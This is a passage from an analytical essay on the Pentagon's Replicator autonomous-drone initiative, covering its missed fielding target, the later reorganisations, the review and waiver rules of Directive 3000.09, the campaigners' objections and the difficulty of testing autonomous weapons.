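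In August 2024, Hicks said in remarks published by the Department of Defense that Replicator was on track to field multiple thousands of autonomous systems by the end of August 2025. She said the same just before leaving office in January 2025.

The most useful evidence comes from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who ran Replicator 1 at DIU until about June 2025. He told the Brookings event that his team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left and had thousands more on contract, "still rolling off the assembly line". Allen counted this as "mission accomplished", but it didn't meet Hicks's own test. She had asked whether the department would field thousands, and the drones still on order had not been fielded.

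"Multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, so if the Pentagon received fewer than 1,000 systems in the 13 months after May 2024, it needed more than 1,000 in the last three months to meet the deadline. Production lines do speed up, so this isn't impossible. But DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported that current and former officials were still talking of hundreds around the deadline, and the Pentagon would not give a number. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the department had fielded only hundreds by then, but it cites the Brookings event, so this is not a separate count.

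Pete Hegseth, who became Secretary of Defense in January 2025, sounded more positive. In testimony that Hicks and Sherman quote, he credited Replicator 1 with "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, which doesn't establish how many had arrived. Hicks and Sherman also mention a September 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that gave delays as one reason for handing the work to a new organisation. They write "We cannot say for sure" about whether industry delivered enough by the deadline. They had been out of government for seven months by then, and they add that the department may have reached the goal since. Replicator 1 very likely missed its target, because someone would probably have announced it if it had succeeded on time.

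Larger totals have appeared since, such as the 1,300 one-way attack drones that the Pentagon fielded to the Middle East in 2026. That figure isn't broken down by model, so it doesn't show how many Replicator orders the factories eventually filled.

The Pentagon could apparently order thousands of drones within two years, but not receive them in that time. Hicks had argued that the main obstacles were ones that determined leaders could remove. That was true of the approvals, but she could not control Congress's late budgets and had little control over the factories. Clark had warned at the hearing that industry was not ready, because the Pentagon had spent too little on uncrewed systems for companies to build the plants. Greenwalt added that drone makers who wanted to expand depended on parts from outside the United States and its allies. Kumar said that DIU had backed new firms knowing they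 might not reach hundreds or thousands of units in time, which made sense for widening the industry but not for meeting a deadline.

The systems that did arrive were useful to at least one unit. Allen recalled an Army commander whose brigade had no modern drones when he took over and then received Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s through Replicator. In May 2025 the commander told DIU that these had been among his most lethal weapons in exercises. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen thought there was a strong case that land forces needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

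### Replicator 2 and the second attempt

Some officials had resented the secrecy around the launch of Replicator 1, so for the second round Hicks and Grady had the services and commands compare several options. Hicks also phoned each service secretary before the launch.

Austin picked defence against small drones from the final list. He had commanded American forces in the Middle East and seen what cheap roadside bombs did to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. He saw small drones as a similar threat. Iran and the groups it backed were using them against American forces in the region, and people had spotted others over military bases in the United States. In a memo of 27 September 2024, Austin directed the department to improve protection for its "most critical installations and force concentrations".

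Eleven months later, on 27 August 2025, Hegseth moved Replicator 2's resources into Joint Interagency Task Force 401, a new organisation that leads all the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The task force announced the first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists the DroneHunter F700, an interceptor drone made by Fortem Technologies, among the systems selected for Replicator.

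More than 15 months had passed since Austin's memo. Replicator 1 had made its first deliveries in nine months, and the steering group's charter allowed 18 months for an entire round. The Pentagon was buying other counter-drone equipment in the meantime, and a change of administration would slow almost any program. But a reporter had raised this weakness with Hicks in November 2023, when he asked how anyone could repeat a process that relied so heavily on the attention of senior leaders. She replied that leadership would always matter and that the right incentives would do the rest. Under the new leaders, Replicator 2 kept its name and subject but slowed down, and a single task force replaced the arrangement in which everyone shared the work.

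### What followed Replicator 1

Spending on cheap autonomous systems has grown far beyond Replicator's $1 billion. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the July 2025 spending law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of capability Replicator 1 bought. Horowitz and colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations counted at least $7.7 billion for precise mass. Both estimates come from people who helped create Replicator, and both depend on which budget lines they chose to include. The July law also doubled DIU's flexible funding to $2 billion. Hegseth told Congress that the 2026 budget would pay for thousands more uncrewed systems, and in November 2025 Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army wanted at least a million drones within two or three years.

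This is roughly what Hicks had hoped for, but it is unclear how much of it Replicator caused. By 2025 anyone following the war in Ukraine could see the case for buying drones in bulk, and Hegseth has pointed to Ukraine when explaining his own reforms. Replicator probably helped by giving the services some experience and a few suppliers with working production lines, but the money might well have come without it.

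The organisation has changed more than the aim. The *Journal* reported that Replicator 1 had passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division of Special Operations Command. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems in July 2026. The new office took authority from the services, according to *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026). By October the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare and reported to the new manager.

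On 30 September 2026 Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a body with "service-like authorities" that will both buy drones and use them in operations. An interim team called Project Agincourt, which DIU's director Owen West helps lead, is preparing for the command.

Hicks had deliberately avoided this kind of centralisation, with Gates's surveillance-drone task force in mind. Hegseth is betting that a permanent command will last where a temporary task force did not. He evidently doesn't think the services learned to move fast enough by themselves, and some officers agree. Colonel Michael Penn, who leads a new task force for small drones, told an Army conference in October that the military was "slower, less effective" than its enemies at adapting new technology (Vincent,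 2026, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*). Penn has reason to stress the problem his task force exists to solve, but his description is close to the one Hicks gave in 2023.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not fully exist yet. The Pentagon needs Congress to pass legislation for it and is aiming for 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December 2026, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that Project Agincourt's leaders had set deadlines for getting the command ready.

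## Can fast fielding be responsible?

Promising thousands of machines by a fixed date gave Hicks a reason to hurry the testing, but she said Replicator would not need to. In 2023 she promised that it would follow the department's existing policies on AI and autonomy, and at a briefing on AI that November she said that a human is always responsible for the use of force. In October 2024 she told a forum that the Pentagon had to adopt AI "not just rapidly, but also responsibly" and could not choose between the two, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*.

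She also argued that clear rules speed up adoption because a company that knows what reviewers will ask can prepare from the start. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) agreed that the Pentagon's clarified policy made autonomous weapons easier to develop. Human Rights Watch (2023) also agreed, but considered this a flaw.

Hicks denied that handling approvals in parallel amounted to concurrency, which means starting production before design and testing are finished. Concurrency has a bad reputation in the Pentagon because of the F-35 fighter. The department began producing the jet years before flight testing was finished. Frank Kendall, the department's acting head of acquisition, called that decision "acquisition malpractice" in 2012. The military then had to modify jets it had already bought.

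Her distinction is sound for the approvals, because five offices can read the same test report in the same month without anyone skipping a test. But DIU didn't announce the companies that would write Replicator's software for making machines cooperate until November 2024, six months after the first deliveries, so the Pentagon was buying machines while that software was still in development. This is a mild form of concurrency, because soldiers could still use each machine alone, and a faulty drone costs far less to replace than a fighter jet.

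### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. Hicks approved the current version in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. Horowitz, whose office handled the update, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. He said the directive "lays out requirements" and "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

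Those requirements depend on who picks the target. The directive itself, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a type of ship does not. An operator who sends a drone against a group of landing craft that a satellite has just photographed is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the drone steers itself over the last few miles. If the operator tells the drone to search the Taiwan Strait and hit any landing craft it finds, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

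Both kinds must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require anyone to approve each shot. This vagueness is one of the main criticisms in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. The American government had already argued, in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while the planners of an air strike may have days to study a building. This is a good argument against a single rule, but it gives outsiders no way to tell when there was too little human judgment.

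The directive's testing rules are more specific. The military services must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". They must also test changes made after the main operational tests. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get input from the operator. These rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, so Replicator had to follow them even though it was not a program of record. But the directive sets no numerical standard. It requires "sufficient confidence", and a risk of unintended attacks that is acceptable "while meeting mission objectives".

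Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. The officials check, among other things, that operators can understand the weapon and shut it off, that the tests were realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

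Most of the machines in Replicator 1 probably needed no such review. The directive does not cover unarmed drones like the Ghost-X. The Switchblade 600, which made up more than half the planned total, has an operator who chooses the target. Hicks could therefore keep her promise for most of the force without doing much to test the strictest part of the policy. That would change if the Pentagon added software that let one of these weapons find its own targets, because the directive treats the modified weapon as new and requires both reviews.

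### The waiver and the exemption

The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need" if one of four officials asks. Hicks held this power while she was Deputy Secretary, and she had also publicly promised thousands of systems by August 2025. One of the four officials was Admiral Grady, the Vice Chairman, who led Replicator's steering group with her and was also one of the reviewers. There is no public evidence that Hicks ever used the waiver, but this arrangement is a poor way to decide whether a deadline is urgent enough to skip a check.

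The waiver covers only the two senior reviews. The separate section on testing still applies, so the services would still have to test the weapon, but no panel of senior officials would have to confirm that they had done it properly. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

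Replicator 2 benefits more from an exemption. The directive requires no senior review for weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire only at objects and an operator can stop them. A system that shoots down drones over an air base fits this description almost exactly. The Navy has had similar weapons since 1980, in the form of automatic guns that shoot down missiles. Such weapons target machines, and waiting for permission to fire may leave too little time to stop an attack.

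However, an operator's supervision is not always enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misclassified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had little time to question the classification. Defences around bases in the United States would operate near civilian aircraft, and the senior reviews don't apply to them, so the ordinary safety reviews are more important.

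Hegseth wants those ordinary reviews to go faster. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September memo that makes the counter-drone task force a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. This could save time much as Hicks intended, because one base would not have to repeat another's work. But the memo also tells reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version in November has officials record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. These rules give reviewers a reason to keep quiet about real safety concerns.

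### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still treated the update as pending in late July, and no new text appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Pentagon could have issued an update without publishing it, but the 2023 version was public, so the update is more likely late.

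The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He was also concerned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident so that an ally would withdraw permission to use its bases. Losing that access would be especially damaging in the Pacific, where the shorter-range drones would probably have to fly from Japanese or Philippine territory.

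The directive is also easy to change because the Pentagon can rewrite it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee voted in June to put the review process into law. The committee's draft would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and it would create a central record of failures and near misses. These records would help answer several objections that campaigners have raised since 2023.

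### The campaigners' objections

The American advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) and 13 other organisations wrote to Austin and Hicks on 26 March 2024. They wanted the Pentagon to renounce autonomous weapons, or at least to say clearly that Replicator would not use them. They argued that battle would put the machines in "novel conditions for which they have not been programmed", and that networked swarms would be even less predictable. They also feared that American ambiguity would set off an arms race.

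The directive partly addresses the concern about novel conditions, because a commander can limit where and for how long a weapon searches for targets. A drone confined for 20 minutes to a patch of sea full of landing craft will encounter fewer unexpected situations than one searching a city. But the Taiwan Strait also carries merchant ships and fishing boats, and a test range can't reproduce everything a desperate opponent might try.

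Hicks had already said that autonomous systems and weapons were "not synonymous". The campaigners quoted her and, with good reason, found the answer inadequate. By May 2024 the Pentagon had confirmed that Replicator included the Switchblade, so the remaining question was whether any Replicator weapon would choose its own targets. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. That silence is defensible, because confirming a review would tell China that the weapon could probably select targets by itself, but it's harder to see what China would learn from an annual count of reviews, refusals and waivers.

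Public Citizen's *Deadly and Imminent*, a report from later in 2024, said the Pentagon had declined to answer the letter. It also accused Replicator of "lower testing thresholds", but didn't identify any test that officials had dropped or weakened. It wrongly said that Pentagon policy requires a human "in the loop" for all essential decisions in war; the directive contains no such rule. Its warning that a person could count as responsible after only launching the weapon is better founded, and Hicks's assurance that a human is always responsible doesn't rule that out.

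The Arms Control Association had raised similar concerns soon after the announcement. In *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) reported that many analysts thought the software was unready and might cause catastrophic accidents if the Pentagon rushed it. His strongest source was Brett Darcey of the drone maker Shield AI, who called it "dangerous" to design software for an aircraft that did not exist yet. But Darcey was talking about the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which Hicks kept out of Replicator. Klare expected the initiative to speed up large projects like that one, but it mostly bought smaller machines that already worked. His warning applies better to the software meant to make those machines work together.

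Klare also quoted Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who objected to "outsourcing killing to machines" on moral grounds. Better testing would not resolve her objection, because she would object even to a machine that never made a mistake. Hicks promised only that the Pentagon would follow its own rules. Someone who thinks those rules permit too much can accept that Hicks kept her promise and still oppose the result.

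### How much testing is enough?

Even a conscientious tester would struggle with some of these machines. Software that recognises ships usually learns from thousands of labelled pictures, and engineers can't work out its rules by reading the code, as they could with an ordinary program. Instead, they have to show it examples and count its mistakes. It may do well on pictures like those it learned from but badly on pictures of a ship in fog or under a tarpaulin.

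Showing that a weapon rarely makes mistakes takes many trials. If it makes no errors in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that it picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. With real Switchblades at $120,000 each, that would cost $360 million, more than a third of Replicator 1's budget. Simulated trials cost very little, but they only show how the weapon behaves in the simulation. A software update can also invalidate earlier results, so each of the quick updates that Hicks counted among the advantages of cheap machines means more testing.

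Testing machines that work together means testing many more cases. Suppose each of ten drones can be searching, following, attacking, returning or out of contact. That gives 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations, and testing each for one minute would take more than 18 years. If the drones are identical and only the number in each state matters, there are 1,001 combinations, which would take about 17 hours. But the drones' positions and the order in which they lose contact usually matter too, so the real number is much larger than 1,001.

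Designers can make the problem easier by limiting what the drones decide together. They might let a group divide up a search area but require a person to approve every attack. A coordination mistake could then waste fuel or leave a gap in the search, but it would not by itself cause an attack. The weakness is the operator's workload. If 100 drones each needed a decision from one operator every minute, the operator would have 0.6 seconds for each. Public Citizen is right that supervision becomes less practical as the number of drones grows, and Replicator's purpose was to field them in large numbers.

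### What the trials found

DIU chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to develop software that could coordinate hundreds or thousands of uncrewed machines, and four other firms to keep the machines in communication. The results of their trials are mostly secret. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Pentagon had struggled to find software that could make large numbers of drones from different manufacturers work together. Clark had told Congress two years earlier that Replicator was neglecting this problem.

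Reuters reported in August 2025 that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a Navy test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix the software, another uncrewed boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error.

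The Pentagon has not named Replicator's boats, so these may not have been among them. But DIU later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which had supplied control software for some of the vessels. This modestly supports Hicks's claim about responsibility, because the Navy found the faults in tests and officials stopped work on software they didn't trust. It also counts against her timetable, because the pause came around Replicator's deadline and boats that still stall or hit each other are far from ready to cooperate in combat.

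No public report describes a Replicator weapon attacking the wrong target after fielding. This is weak reassurance, since the Pentagon has not said how many it has used or what they hit. Users have reported other kinds of faults. The Army commander who praised his new drones in May 2025 also had a long list of things to fix. His experience supports General Berger's argument at Brookings that the military should field a "60% solution" and improve it with its users' help, because they find problems that no laboratory would.

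Berger's approach suits a scout drone whose faults are a short battery life or a confusing screen. It is much less suitable for a weapon that selects its own targets, because a fault may be discovered only when the weapon attacks a fishing boat. The sensible course would be to field the airframe early and hold back the targeting software until it has passed stricter tests. The directive permits this, but there is no public record of whether Replicator's managers did so. Hicks and Sherman describe the meetings and the money in detail but say very little about what standards the machines had to meet in testing.

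The Pentagon's capacity to check such things has since shrunk. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing independently of the services, to cut its staff from 94 to 46. He also ended its contractor support, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order came too late to explain much about Replicator 1. Its direct effect on small drones may be limited, because the services run most of the tests themselves and the office approves test plans mainly for the largest programmes. But the directive also relies on the office to set standards for testing autonomous weapons and for collecting data once they are in use. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft, however, would make the office responsible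 for checking that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts.
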